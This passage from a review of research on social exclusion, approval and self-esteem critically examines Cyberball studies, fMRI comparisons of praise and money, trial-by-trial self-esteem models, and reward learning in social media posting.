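The money experiments fit the model well. Payment didn't change how people felt during the game, but van Beest and colleagues report that ostracised people were less likely to retaliate later if exclusion had been profitable. People also recover. *Intrapersonal and interpersonal processes of social exclusion* (Kawamoto, Ura and Nittono, 2015) describes a study in which ostracised and included people reported the same need satisfaction after 45 minutes, although socially anxious people recovered more slowly.

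The model also makes a riskier prediction, that circumstances should change people's later responses more than their immediate ones. Hartgerink and colleagues tested this on experiments that varied something besides exclusion, such as who the other players were. The table shows how much, on average, this second factor changed the effect of ostracism, in standard deviations.

| Measures included | First measure | Last measure |
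|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| All measures of the four needs | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Needs during the game, then needs afterwards | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Williams's combined needs score | 0.18 | 0.93 |

The model predicts a larger number in the last column, but only the second and fourth rows have one. The 0.93 comes from only three studies. Publication bias may also have inflated the overall figure for the first measure. Hartgerink and colleagues, including Williams, called the support "tenuous". They calculated that a proper test would need 2,186 participants, whereas the experiments had 110 on average. It is reasonable to believe that people react first and reflect later, but the claim that the first reaction ignores circumstances has much weaker support.

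### Other explanations

Participants who have just been left out of the game and then see a statement about feeling rejected can guess the hypothesis, and may report what they think the researchers want to hear (a demand effect). But people guessing what the researchers expected would probably have reported less distress when the Klan or a computer excluded them. The effects also outlast the game. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, ostracised participants were still in a worse mood after the researchers had explained the deception, and they reported a more negative impact of the experiment several hours after leaving the laboratory.

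Less direct measures give mixed results. In that study, ostracism did not affect implicit self-esteem, which researchers measure without asking people directly, though such measures have problems too. Erel and colleagues timed how quickly people recognised words related to exclusion, and the results suggested that the robots had made people think about exclusion. But being left out by two robots could bring the word "invisible" to mind without hurting much. Demand effects probably inflate the questionnaire scores but are unlikely to account for them entirely.

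A second alternative is that people dislike having their expectations broken. Most expect a fair share of the throws, and in Cyberball they usually receive a few before the throws stop. Weschke and Niedeggen (2016), in *Target and Non-Target Processing during Oddball and Cyberball*, tested this by showing two groups of 15 people physically similar displays. One group believed they were playing catch with people whose photographs appeared on the screen. The other saw letters instead of photographs and thought they were doing a reaction-time task. In both groups, the ball or circle came to the participant on 33% of trials in the first half and 17% in the second.

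Both groups noticed the change, and electrodes on the scalp recorded similar responses to it. But among the people who thought they were playing catch, belonging fell from 3.80 to 2.53 on the five-point scale and negative mood rose sharply. In the other group, belonging (4.11 to 3.98) and mood barely changed. A broken expectation is therefore not enough to cause distress without a social setting. Williams mentions a similar result by Law and Williams, in which a version of the game with no human features caused no distress unless participants started to think of the moving objects as having a will of their own.

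Expectations could still matter within a social setting. A prediction error for throws would be negative after exclusion and positive after extra throws, which fits the finding that people who get more than their share feel best. If feelings followed this error, though, people should get used to exclusion. Someone who expects a third of the throws and learns at a rate of 0.1 will expect only about 4% of them after 20 throws without the ball, so each further miss should have little effect. But Kawamoto and colleagues found that negative feelings build up as exclusion continues. A running total of errors would explain this better than the latest error does. People may also be reacting to a broken norm, since players think they owe each other fair turns as well as predicting them.

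The hardest objection to answer is that some of the questionnaire's statements are close to plain descriptions of the game. Participants rate whether the other players interacted with them a lot, whether the others decided everything, and whether they themselves could significantly alter events. An ostracised player who didn't care at all should still score badly on these. Because such answers would be the same whether the other players were friends, Klan supporters or a computer, the questionnaire would make people look less sensitive to who or what excluded them than they are.

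Several results are consistent with this. The effect was largest in the 19 typical studies, all of which used needs questionnaires. The bomb reduced the effect on mood by a larger proportion than the effect on needs, as it should if part of the needs score only reflects who got the ball. In Weschke and Niedeggen's ball game, self-esteem fell by 0.42 points while belonging fell by 1.27. Self-esteem also fell by 0.18 in the group with letters on the screen, which was just short of significant, so part of the 0.42 may have nothing to do with other people. However, mood does fall in Cyberball, and the Klan result held up when Fayant and colleagues measured hurt more directly. So the questionnaire didn't create the effect, though it exaggerates the effect's size and probably understates how much it depends on who does the excluding.

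### Random exclusion and the input to the system

In the scripted version of Cyberball, the other players cannot choose whom they throw to, so their behaviour implies no more about the participant than random assignment did in Leary's experiments. Being excluded still caused distress.

Part of the answer may be that the two lines of research measure different things. Exclusion could reduce a person's sense of belonging and control without making her think less of herself, as seems to have happened with the robots. This can't be the whole answer, because Zadro and colleagues found that exclusion by a computer also lowered self-esteem. Timing may also matter, since Cyberball researchers usually ask how people felt during the game, whereas Leary's participants rated themselves after hearing the explanation.

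What people witness probably matters more. Leary's participants learned of their exclusion and the reason for it in a single announcement. A Cyberball player watches the ball go to someone else 20 or 30 times, and an explanation given beforehand may do little to counter that. This would also fit Blackhart and colleagues' finding that rejection lowered self-esteem more when the news came from the rejecter than from the experimenter. A good test would be a game in which a visible roll of a die decides each throw, with self-esteem measured separately during the game and after it. If self-esteem still fell, the pattern of throws would be enough to lower it, and if it didn't, the other players would have to at least appear to choose their throws for exclusion to have that effect.

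If this is right, the first input to the human system is a rough cue that usually goes with being valued, rather than a belief about how much others value us. One such cue is the share of turns or attention we get from things that seem to act for themselves. Beliefs about who those others are, and why they behave as they do, would mostly correct the reading afterwards. Sociometer theory can accommodate this, but the sociometer would then measure relational value only indirectly, and simple tricks could make it give false readings.

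Cyberball can't show that the fast, undiscriminating response to exclusion is innate, because the average participant is about 20 and has spent years in playgrounds and classrooms where being passed over usually meant rejection. If someone copied the system into a machine but included only the early trigger, the machine would seek attention from anything that seemed to act, and a simple program that threw it the ball all day would satisfy it completely.

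## Praise and money in the same scanner

The questionnaires in Cyberball studies partly measure who got the ball, regardless of how the players felt. A brain scan doesn't depend on how questionnaire items are worded. It also lets researchers compare approval with something everyone agrees is rewarding, such as money.

In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned the same 19 people while they won money and while they read what strangers supposedly thought of them. The striatum responded to both. Most of the striatum lies above its ventral part and consists of the larger caudate nucleus and putamen.

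### Cards and compliments

Wake and Izuma later reanalysed the data and described the procedure in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards* (2017). On the first day of scanning, participants played a card game in which they picked one of three cards each turn and received 0, 30 or 60 yen. Their choices didn't affect their winnings, because the researchers had decided in advance whether each block of eight turns would pay a lot, a little or nothing.

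After the game, participants filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera. The researchers told them that other people would judge them on this material and that they would see the verdicts in the next scan. In that scan, they saw a photograph of themselves with a word or phrase that supposedly gave someone's impression of them, but everyone got the same descriptions. Another 33 people had rated how desirable each description was, and the researchers used these ratings to sort the descriptions into blocks of six that were very flattering, mildly flattering or not flattering.

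Participants also saw impressions of other people, because a pleasant word such as "kind" might have the same effect no matter whom it describes.

Both money and praise raised activity in the caudate and putamen, most clearly on the left. In the left caudate, activity rose with the size of the reward in both experiments. NIPS (2008), the Japanese institute where the researchers worked, announced that the striatum seems to process social reward much as it does money. Scientific American's *For the Brain, Cash Is Good, Status Is Better* reported that the striatum responded to monetary "wins and losses", but nobody could lose money in this game because the lowest payment was zero.

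Testing the same people with graded amounts of both rewards was a good design, and better than comparing a single level of each. But participants always played for money first, so the two experiments differed in familiarity with the scanner as well as in the reward. Participants also learned from the compliments what strangers thought of them, and they may have expected a lukewarm opinion. In that case, the striatum could have been responding to a pleasant surprise rather than to approval itself.

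### Giving while watched

If approval is a reward, people should be willing to pay for it. In *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009) asked 23 people in a scanner whether they would give ¥500 (about US$5) to each of 78 real charities or keep the money. Each charity came up twice, once with two observers on the screen and once with two empty chairs. The observers were recorded actors who kept their faces neutral, so participants could expect approval but never received any. At the end, the researchers picked one of the 156 decisions at random and carried it out.

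On average, participants gave 33.3 times out of 78 when watched and 31.3 times when alone. Izuma and colleagues call this effect "powerful", but it amounts to two extra gifts. Each gift also cost only about ¥3 on average, since only one decision in 156 would count.

The observers made a clear difference only for charities that participants considered moderately important. That makes sense if people add approval to the other benefits of giving. Suppose that giving to a charity is worth b yen to a participant, and that looking generous instead of selfish is worth another s yen. She gives in private if b > 500, and in public if b + s > 500. Being watched therefore changes her decision only if b lies between 500 − s and 500. If b were spread evenly between ¥0 and ¥1,000 across the 78 charities, and being watched changed two decisions, s would be about ¥26.

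Asked whether the observers had influenced their choices, 21 of the 22 participants who answered said no. Izuma and colleagues suggest that people may weigh approval without being aware of it. Many of the participants may have been right, though, since the observers' average effect was two decisions in 78.

The left ventral striatum was more active before public gifts than before private ones. Before decisions to keep the money, it tended to be less active in public, but this difference was not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people value approval than that they want to avoid disapproval. General excitement at being watched is an unlikely explanation for the results, because it should have raised activity before both kinds of decision.

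However, the effect is probably smaller than it looks because of the way the researchers selected brain regions. Izuma and colleagues looked for the effect mainly in parts of the striatum that had already responded strongly before public gifts and before private refusals, the two conditions they predicted would produce the highest activity. In noisy data, this favours voxels where those two conditions happened to come out high by chance, which biases the test towards the predicted result. The finding is probably not just a product of the selection, because a small patch of the left ventral striatum outside the selected area showed the same pattern, though at a looser statistical threshold.

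### Does one region mean one code?

To choose between ¥500 and looking generous, a person has to compare them somehow. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain converts different rewards to a single scale, and many researchers suspect the striatum is involved. Izuma and colleagues acknowledge that the charity experiment didn't establish this, because they did not look for where the brain compares the two options.

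Overlapping brain responses to praise and money don't establish that the same neurons respond to both. Each voxel covers many neurons, so some could respond to praise and others, mixed in among them, to money. In *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making*, Ruff and Fehr set out two possibilities. Either the same neural processes assign value to social and non-social things, or people have evolved dedicated circuitry for social value, which may sit right beside the circuitry for non-social value.

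Wake and Izuma tried to test whether the same neurons handle both praise and money by comparing patterns within a region instead of its overall activity. If they do, the voxels that respond most to money should also respond most to praise. The two patterns correlated in the left caudate, but only at 0.069 on average. The left putamen had also responded clearly to both rewards, but its patterns did not correlate significantly, nor did those in the right caudate or right putamen. A wider search of the striatum found correlations in the nucleus accumbens on both sides, peaking at about 0.09 and 0.11.

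The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort brain images into categories, to distinguish high-paying blocks from blocks that paid nothing. They then tested whether it could distinguish flattering blocks from unflattering ones. They also did the reverse, training on the flattering and unflattering blocks and testing on the money blocks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

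| Reward used in training | Correct when tested on money | Correct when tested on praise |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Praise | 55.3% | 56.6% |

An accuracy of 59.9% is 91 correct out of 152 images (eight from each of 19 people), where guessing would give 76. The classifiers were not very accurate, but they did almost as well on the other reward as on the one they had learned from.

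This result fits a shared code, but a difference in overall activity could also explain it. Wake and Izuma chose the left caudate because both rewards had raised its overall activity. A classifier could learn to associate more activity in the region with more money, and the same rule would then work for praise. Wake and Izuma do not describe any step that removes this overall difference. If they took none, the successful decoding may add little to the evidence from the original overlap.

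The correlations are better evidence, because the average level of activity doesn't affect them. Still, they might partly reflect other things the tasks have in common, such as looking at a screen. Wake and Izuma also found that, in all four regions, the pattern for high praise of oneself resembled the pattern for faint praise of someone else. They suggest that both might be pleasurable, the second as schadenfreude, though they call this speculative. It seems at least as likely that the patterns matched because participants were reading descriptions of people in both cases.

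Wake and Izuma conclude from the small correlations that only a small subset of neurons responds to both rewards. The size of a correlation can't show this by itself, since noise in the scans would also shrink it. But recordings from single neurons in animals, which they review, do point the same way:

- In monkeys, 6% of striatal neurons carried information about both juice and social images, such as pictures of females' hindquarters.
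- In rats, 8% of neurons in the nucleus accumbens responded to both juice and a drug, and another study found 15% for juice and alcohol.
- In monkeys, none of the neurons tested in the ventral striatum responded to both juice and cocaine.

These figures also weaken the choice Ruff and Fehr offer. Juice and cocaine are both non-social, yet they too seem to involve largely separate neurons. So finding separate neurons for praise and money would not show that people have special circuitry for social value. The brain may keep most rewards apart at this level and combine them elsewhere, or in the minority of neurons that respond to several.

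Some neurons in the striatum carry specifically social information. According to *The role of the striatum in social behavior* (Báez-Mendoza and Schultz, 2013), they link an animal's own reward either to its own actions or to another's. An animal needs this information to learn whose actions bring it food, but averaging over thousands of neurons would hide it.

### Larger samples, and which reward is stronger

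A study of nineteen people can't settle much, but later studies have generally found the same basic overlap. Most of them use a reaction-time task. Participants see a cue that shows the possible reward, such as coins or a smiling face. After a short delay a target appears, and they get the reward if they press a button quickly enough.

*Love is analogous to money in human brain* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 21 comparisons on the anticipation of social reward, with 696 participants, and 94 on the anticipation of money, with 2,060. Both kinds of anticipation engaged the ventral striatum, the anterior insula, the supplementary motor area and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies the striatum with dopamine. Gu and colleagues take this as support for a common currency. But the supplementary motor area helps to prepare movements, and participants in these tasks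 are usually getting ready to press a button whatever the reward, so some of the shared activity may come from the task itself. Pooling studies also makes the overlap more certain without improving the spatial resolution, so it can't show whether the same neurons respond to both rewards.

The overlap is less clear when people receive the reward. In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, a 2025 study of 20 people, cues for money activated the putamen and nearby regions on both sides, and cues for social reward activated them on the right. Receiving the rewards mainly activated regions towards the back of the brain. Prediction error may explain this. Researchers often adjust the difficulty so that people succeed about two thirds of the time. Someone who expects to succeed with a probability of 0.67 gets an error of only 0.33 when she does, because she already expected much of the reward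 after seeing the cue.

Studies disagree about which reward produces the stronger response:

- *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* found no significant difference between the anticipation of money and of social reward, although 20 people would reveal only a large one.
- *The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing*, also from 2025, compared trials that adolescents and young adults got right with trials that they got wrong. The ventral striatum responded more to success in both the monetary and the social task, and no single region differed significantly between the tasks. Some of this response may reflect the satisfaction of being right.
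- *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a study of psychosis, found that both kinds of incentive engaged the ventral striatum on both sides.
- *Your smile won't affect me*, which studied people with a range of psychiatric diagnoses, found a response in the ventral striatum only to anticipated social reward. The active areas were tiny, at two voxels on one side and three on the other.
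- In *Assessment of Reward-Related Brain Function After a Single Dose of Oxytocin*, a trial in autism, every cue activated the ventral striatum. The response was no greater for social reward than for money, or even for a reward than for no reward.

These samples differ a good deal, but the larger problem is that ranking money against social rewards makes little sense without a common scale for the two. In *Neural mechanisms underlying reward processing and social cognition*, a 2025 replication with Japanese participants, the ventral striatum's response to a cue rose with the amount of money on offer, so a researcher could presumably make the response to money exceed the response to smiles by offering more money. In *Your smile won't affect me*, participants rated faces as more rewarding than the pictures of wallets that stood for money, so it isn't surprising that faces produced more activity.

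To compare praise and money fairly, researchers would first measure how much money each person would give up for a particular compliment, then scan the person's responses to that compliment and to that sum. If the brain uses a common currency, the two responses should be about equal. If praise still produced more activity than a sum of equal value, something other than value would have to explain the difference.

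### Reputation and likes

Meshi and colleagues (2013) also tried to connect these responses with how people behave online. In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, they used a card game and descriptions much like those of the 2008 experiment, but improved on it by sorting the descriptions by how desirable the participants themselves found them. Large wins activated the ventral striatum more than small ones. People whose nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to gains in their own reputation than to gains in other people's used social media more.

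This correlation has at least two possible explanations. People who find praise especially rewarding may be drawn to social media, or people who spend a lot of time there may become more sensitive to praise. The researchers measured social media use and the response to praise in the same period, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would take an experiment that changed people's use of social media, or scans of people before they started using it.

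Lauren Sherman and colleagues (2016) scanned adolescents as they viewed photographs, including their own, in an imitation of Instagram where the researchers controlled the number of likes. The nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to the adolescents' own photographs when these seemed to have many likes.

Whether a number of likes seems large presumably depends on what someone is used to. *Neural signatures of socially shaped self-worth* (2025), a meta-analysis, links the ventral striatum to prediction errors from social feedback and from comparison with others. On that view, 50 likes would please someone who usually gets 20 and disappoint someone who usually gets 200. The 2008 experiment couldn't test this because the researchers didn't ask participants what they expected strangers to think of them.

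### Valuable, but innate or learned?

The best-supported conclusion is that the brain treats approval as valuable. The response in the striatum grew with the amount of praise, and in the charity experiment people gave up a little money when others could see them do it. A response in the striatum alone would support this conclusion only by reverse inference.

These findings do not settle whether approval is a primary or a learned reward, because the striatum responds both to primary rewards such as food and drink and to learned ones such as money. A number beside a photograph is also clearly a learned signal.

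Better evidence for a common currency would, if anything, make striatal activity less informative here. A common scale is useful because it measures value regardless of source. Knowing that something is worth ¥500, for example, doesn't tell anyone whether it is a meal or a gift voucher.

A scanning session is much too short to distinguish a slowly fading reward from one that never fades. A learned reward should lose its value when nothing follows it, and the strangers who gave compliments in the 2008 experiment were not going to feed or protect anyone. But if approval has accompanied other good things for 20 years, its value may change very slowly, perhaps with a learning rate of 0.001. Under the rule for updating expectations, approval would then still have about 90% of its learned value after 100 compliments that led to nothing (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

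The charity experiment suggests a simple way to build a similar motive into a machine, which would multiply the approval it expects for an action by some weight and add the result to the action's other benefits. The scans don't provide the weight, because nobody has matched praise and money for value, and they don't show what should count as approval.

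## Predicting who will like you: a model of self-esteem fitted trial by trial

To separate approval from pleasant surprise, researchers need to know what people expected. In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017) had people predict whether each stranger approved of them before seeing the answer. They could then estimate the social prediction error on each trial, which is the approval received minus the approval expected, and test whether self-esteem changes with it.

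The result matters a good deal for sociometer theory. If self-esteem tracks approval, a person surrounded by admirers should feel good about herself indefinitely, but if it tracks surprise, that feeling should fade as she comes to expect their approval.

### The task

Forty young adults each posted a personal profile online. A week later, the researchers told them that 184 strangers had read and judged their profiles, though a computer had actually generated the judgments. The strangers supposedly fell into four groups by how generously they judged everyone in the study, with approval rates of 85%, 70%, 30% and 15%. Participants knew in advance how the groups ranked but not the percentages.

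On each trial, a participant in the scanner saw a rater's name and a colour that showed the rater's group. She predicted whether that person liked her, waited six seconds, and saw a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or, occasionally, an empty circle that gave no feedback. After every two or three trials, she moved a cursor along a line from "very bad" to "very good" to show how she felt about herself at that moment. Everyone received 80 approvals and 80 disapprovals.

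Participants took the groups into account. They predicted a thumbs-up 95% of the time from the most generous group, and 87%, 30% and 13% of the time from the other three.

### From verdicts to self-esteem

The first part of the model is the basic update rule, with a separate expectation for each group:

SPE = F − E

E(new) = E + η × SPE

F is the feedback, which Will and colleagues coded as 1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for no verdict. E is the feedback the participant expects from that group, SPE is the social prediction error, and η is the learning rate.

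The second part turns the errors into self-esteem on trial t:

self-esteem(t) = w₀ + w₁ × [SPE(t) + γ × SPE(t−1) + γ² × SPE(t−2) + …] + ε

Here w₀ is the person's baseline during the task, and w₁ is how strongly errors affect self-esteem. The forgetting factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the effect of old errors fades. The last term, ε, is random noise.

The baseline averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate and the error weight each averaged about 0.04, and the forgetting factor averaged about 0.65.

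Suppose a participant with these average values has learned exactly how generous each group is. She expects 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 from the 85% group. Approval gives an error of 0.30 and raises her self-esteem by 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012. Disapproval gives an error of −1.70 and lowers it by 0.068, nearly six times as much.

| Group's approval rate | Expected feedback | Effect of approval | Effect of disapproval |
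|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.70 | +0.012 | −0.068 |
| 70% | 0.40 | +0.024 | −0.056 |
| 30% | −0.40 | +0.056 | −0.024 |
| 15% | −0.70 | +0.068 | −0.012 |

These effects fade quickly, with 65% remaining after one trial and about 8% after six. Beliefs about the groups change much more slowly, because each error shifts an expectation by only 4% of the error's size.

In each row of the table, the gains and losses cancel out. Out of 100 verdicts from the most generous group, 85 approvals add 85 × 0.012 = 1.02 and 15 disapprovals subtract 15 × 0.068 = 1.02. Once the participant's expectations are accurate, her self-esteem therefore averages 0.73 whether the most generous group or the harshest is rating her.

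The same thing happens with unbroken approval. Suppose she meets a new group, expects as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up (E = 0), and gets only approval. Her self-esteem climbs from 0.73 to a peak of about 0.82 after six approvals. It then falls, because each approval is a little less surprising than the last, to 0.79 after 20 approvals, 0.75 after 50, and 0.73 again after 100. One thumbs-down at that point would lower it by about 0.08. If self-esteem depended only on a sum of past approvals, weighted toward recent ones, and not on expectations, it would have risen to about 0.84 and stayed there.

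Will and colleagues conclude that self-esteem indicates how much our social standing has changed recently, rather than a running total of acceptance. This seems right for the part of self-esteem that prediction errors explain, but the equation doesn't explain the baseline, w₀, which is estimated from each person's ratings. This baseline corresponds to Leary's trait self-esteem. Years of being loved or ignored could still raise or lower it, and a single session in a scanner can't show whether they do.

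### How much do expectations matter?

If self-esteem follows the prediction error, it should rise with approval and, for a given verdict, be lower when people expected more approval. The ratings showed both effects. Self-esteem rose most after approval from the harshest group and fell most after disapproval from the kindest. But the effect of expectations was small. Changes in self-esteem correlated at 0.18 with the verdict. With the verdict controlled for, their correlation with expectations was −0.06, so expectations accounted for less than half a percent of the variation.

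The case for expectations therefore relies heavily on comparing whole models. Will and colleagues compared them using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with every extra parameter, so lower is better. The table shows the differences in total BIC divided by the 40 participants.

| Model | Variation in self-esteem explained | BIC gap per person |
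|---|---|---|
| Errors, learning and a bias towards predicting approval | 31% | 0 |
| Same, without the bias | 29% | 6 |
| Correct expectations from the start, no learning | 25% | 26 |
| Separate effect of expectations added | 34% | 3 |

The model without learning scored much worse, but the score covers participants' predictions as well as their self-esteem, and the fit to self-esteem alone worsened only moderately. A model that used the verdicts but ignored expectations also did worse than a comparable model that included expectations.

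The last row of the table shows a model in which people feel better about themselves merely because they are about to hear from someone friendly. In earlier experiments with money, the prospect of a reward raised people's mood before they received anything. Will and colleagues conclude that self-esteem doesn't work this way. However, this model explained slightly more of the variation than the one without the effect and scored only three points per person worse, so self-esteem and mood may not actually differ in this respect.

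Participants might also have moved the cursor up after a thumbs-up because they thought they should. To check, the researchers later had them rate their own self-esteem while watching another person receive verdicts. The changes seen in the main task occurred only when participants were judged themselves, so they weren't mechanically following any thumb on the screen. They could still have been giving the ratings they thought were expected, because someone who had guessed the purpose of the experiment would also know that a stranger's popularity shouldn't affect her own self-esteem.

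Other researchers use equations that make quite different predictions. In *Brain mediators of biased social learning of self-perception in social anxiety disorder* (2023), self-esteem moves part of the way towards each verdict:

self-esteem(new) = self-esteem + α × (verdict − self-esteem)

The learning rate α can differ between good and bad news. This equation also has an error term, but it is the difference between the verdict and how the person feels about herself, rather than between the verdict and what she expected others to say. Under steady praise, self-esteem would rise until it matched the praise and stay there. A long run of approval from a group that people had learned to trust would be a good way to test this rule against that of Will and colleagues.

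### Slow to expect approval, quick to feel it

The model uses each error twice, to update what a person expects from others and how she feels about herself. A second study suggests that these updates are separate processes. Will, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem*, recruited from a pool of 2,402 young people whose self-esteem they had already measured. They scanned 30 people from the bottom tenth and 31 from the top tenth during almost the same task.

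The low self-esteem group predicted approval in 47% of trials and the high self-esteem group in 53%, although both received the same feedback. The difference was largest for the mildly generous raters, who approved 67% of the time. The high group predicted approval from these raters in 83% of trials and the low group in 66%.

People with low self-esteem also learned more slowly, with a median learning rate of 0.01 compared with 0.05 in the other group. After 40 verdicts from one group of raters, someone with the lower rate has corrected about 33% of a mistaken expectation, and someone with the higher rate about 87%. In a control task, both groups learned equally well how much raters liked another person, so people with low self-esteem were not worse at learning in general.

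Yet their ratings of how they felt about themselves varied more, by 0.12 on average (in standard deviations) against 0.08 in the high group. People with lower self-esteem on the day of the scan tended to have a larger error weight w₁ (correlation −0.36), although w₁ did not differ significantly between the groups. Learning rates and error weights were essentially uncorrelated (−0.07). A person can therefore be upset by a thumbs-down, or pleased by a thumbs-up, without changing her view of what the next person will think.

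The people who expected the least approval in this study felt worst about themselves, averaging 0.62 against 0.80, although the model implies that pessimism should raise self-esteem. Someone who expects an even split from raters who approve 70% of the time gets an average prediction error of 0.40, which should keep her self-esteem about 0.05 above its baseline until she learns to expect more approval. The model fits the pessimistic participants only by giving them a lower baseline, so it describes how their self-esteem fluctuates but doesn't explain why it is low.

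Both studies linked the model's parameters to symptoms such as anxiety and depressed mood. People with more symptoms tended to have lower baselines and larger error weights. The overall correlations were very high, at 0.87 and 0.79, but the statistical method finds the combination of measures that correlates best. With about 20 measures and 40 people in the first study, it would find a high correlation even in noise. The second study found broadly the same pattern, which is more reassuring.

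### What the scans add

In the 2017 study, activity in the ventral striatum and an adjoining part of the vACC rose with the social prediction error. Activity in the vmPFC rose with the changes in self-esteem that the model calculated. Will and colleagues suggest that the brain may evaluate the self much as it evaluates other things, with errors represented in the striatum and updated values in the vmPFC.

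The scans are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because approval always produces a positive error in this task and disapproval a negative one. For someone with accurate expectations, the error and the verdict correlate at about 0.82, so a region that responded to any approval, expected or not, would also seem to track the error. The researchers checked that expectations had their own negative effect on the self-esteem ratings, but in the brain analysis they entered the error as a single number and did not test expectations separately.

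The proposal that the two regions have different roles has a similar problem. With a forgetting factor of 0.65, the change in self-esteem from one trial to the next correlates at about 0.9 with the latest error. The researchers searched for these two nearly identical signals in separate analyses, and could easily have found different regions by chance.

The main results held up reasonably well. In 2020, Will and colleagues again found that the error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, at a location they had fixed in advance from the first study. They also replicated the vmPFC result, though its peak was about 15 millimetres from the original. The first study's link between stronger insula responses and psychological vulnerability did not replicate. The striatal response also did not differ between people with high and low self-esteem, although the sample of 61 may have been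 too small to detect a modest difference.

### A speedometer of approval

*Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* (Low, Hopper and colleagues, 2022) represents each expectation as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible a person finds each possible approval rate. Unlike a single number, the curve also captures how sure the person is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape and work roughly like counts of past approvals and disapprovals. The expected approval rate is α / (α + β).

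Someone with α = 1 and β = 3 expects a quarter of a group to like her, and so does someone with α = 10 and β = 30. After one more approval, the first person's estimate rises to 2/5, or 40%, while the second person's rises only to 11/41, or 27%. The same updating rule therefore gives early verdicts more weight than later ones. *Jumping to attributions during social evaluation* (Lau, Norman and colleagues, 2024) also presents a model of this pattern of fast first inferences followed by refinement.

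In Low and colleagues' model, self-esteem comes from a second beta distribution:

1. After each verdict, the error is 1 minus the expected approval rate for approval, or 0 minus that rate for disapproval.
2. Positive errors add to the α of the second distribution and negative errors add to its β, while older evidence fades.
3. The model draws a value at random from this distribution and converts it into a rating between 0 and 1. The conversion allows for the person's usual level of self-esteem and sensitivity to feedback.

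If approval keeps exceeding expectations, α grows relative to β and self-esteem rises, but if approval only meets expectations, α and β stay in balance. Low and colleagues therefore compare self-esteem to a car's speedometer. The level of approval corresponds to the car's position, and self-esteem shows how fast that level is rising or falling.

They developed the model on 60 people and tested it on another 61. All but 21 of these people came from the two earlier studies, so the test was new but used mostly existing data. The new model beat the older one in both samples.

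The new model's advantage over the older one is much larger by the mean than by the median. In the first sample, its median BIC score was about 5 points better, but its mean was 102 points better. In the second sample, the gaps were 14 and 266. Low and colleagues report that the new model did equally well or slightly better for most people and vastly better for about 10%. If 54 of the 60 people in the first sample had an advantage of 5 points, the other six would need almost 1,000 points each to produce that mean.

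The new model's average advantage came entirely from the self-esteem ratings. It predicted participants' guesses no better than the older model did. A likely explanation is that a few people kept the cursor in almost the same place, perhaps at the top of the scale, where a model restricted to the scale's range can fit extremely well. Low and colleagues showed that a similar restriction didn't help the older model, but they didn't also give it the new model's way of generating random variation.

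The comparison also doesn't test the speedometer idea very directly. Both models add up prediction errors whose influence fades over time, so both make self-esteem depend on change. They differ mainly in how they handle certainty and noise. And each group's approval rate stayed constant during the task. A better experiment would compare raters who gradually become kinder or harsher with raters who stay equally kind throughout.

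Low and colleagues also code disapproval as 0 instead of −1 in their version of the 2017 model. At the same error weight, this would halve the changes in self-esteem in the worked examples but keep the same pattern.

Using separate learning rates for approval and disapproval did not improve the older model enough to justify the extra parameter. Neither did adding a boost to self-esteem for correct predictions, so at least in this task, correctly predicting a rejection apparently did not soften its effect on self-esteem.

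### Likes and the urge to post

Participants in these experiments could learn what others thought of them but not how to earn approval, because nothing they did in the scanner affected whether anyone liked them. *Lack of optimistic bias during social evaluation learning reflects reduced positive self-beliefs* (2024) isolates learning about others' opinions even more clearly, because participants had to work out from feedback whether a computer liked them or a fictional person.

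People on social media can act on what they learn. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They adapted a theory of how quickly rats press a lever for food. In their model, the user chooses how long to wait before posting again, weighing the effort of posting in quick succession against the likes missed by waiting.

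In a simple version, posting after a gap of τ days takes C/τ in effort, and each day of waiting forgoes a reward of R. The sum of effort and lost reward, C/τ + Rτ, is lowest when τ = √(C/R). If someone's likes per day quadruple, the best gap between posts halves.

Users posted sooner when likes had been plentiful. On Instagram, the gaps between posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter. The learning model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which people post at a constant average rate.

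But that is a weak competitor, and likes might correlate with posting for other reasons. Someone on holiday, for example, may have better photographs and more time to post them. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People took about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce. This is better evidence that likes affect posting, though it comes from a single short session and is only moderately strong statistically (p = 0.013).

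Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) tested the theory against stronger alternatives in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*. Using posts by 2,696 Twitter users, they compared seven models, including models of gradual drift and of habit, in which people keep posting at about the same rate as before. A mixture of habit and reward learning performed best, and also outperformed Lindström and colleagues' model. Users tended to post again sooner after a post that got more likes than usual, which the models without reward learning couldn't reproduce, but the standardised effect was only 0.03.

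Frequent posters relied more on habit, and some may hardly respond to likes at all, so heavy use is not necessarily a sign of a strong desire for approval. Younger people and women relied slightly more on reward learning. Turner and colleagues found no link between wellbeing and any of the learning measures.

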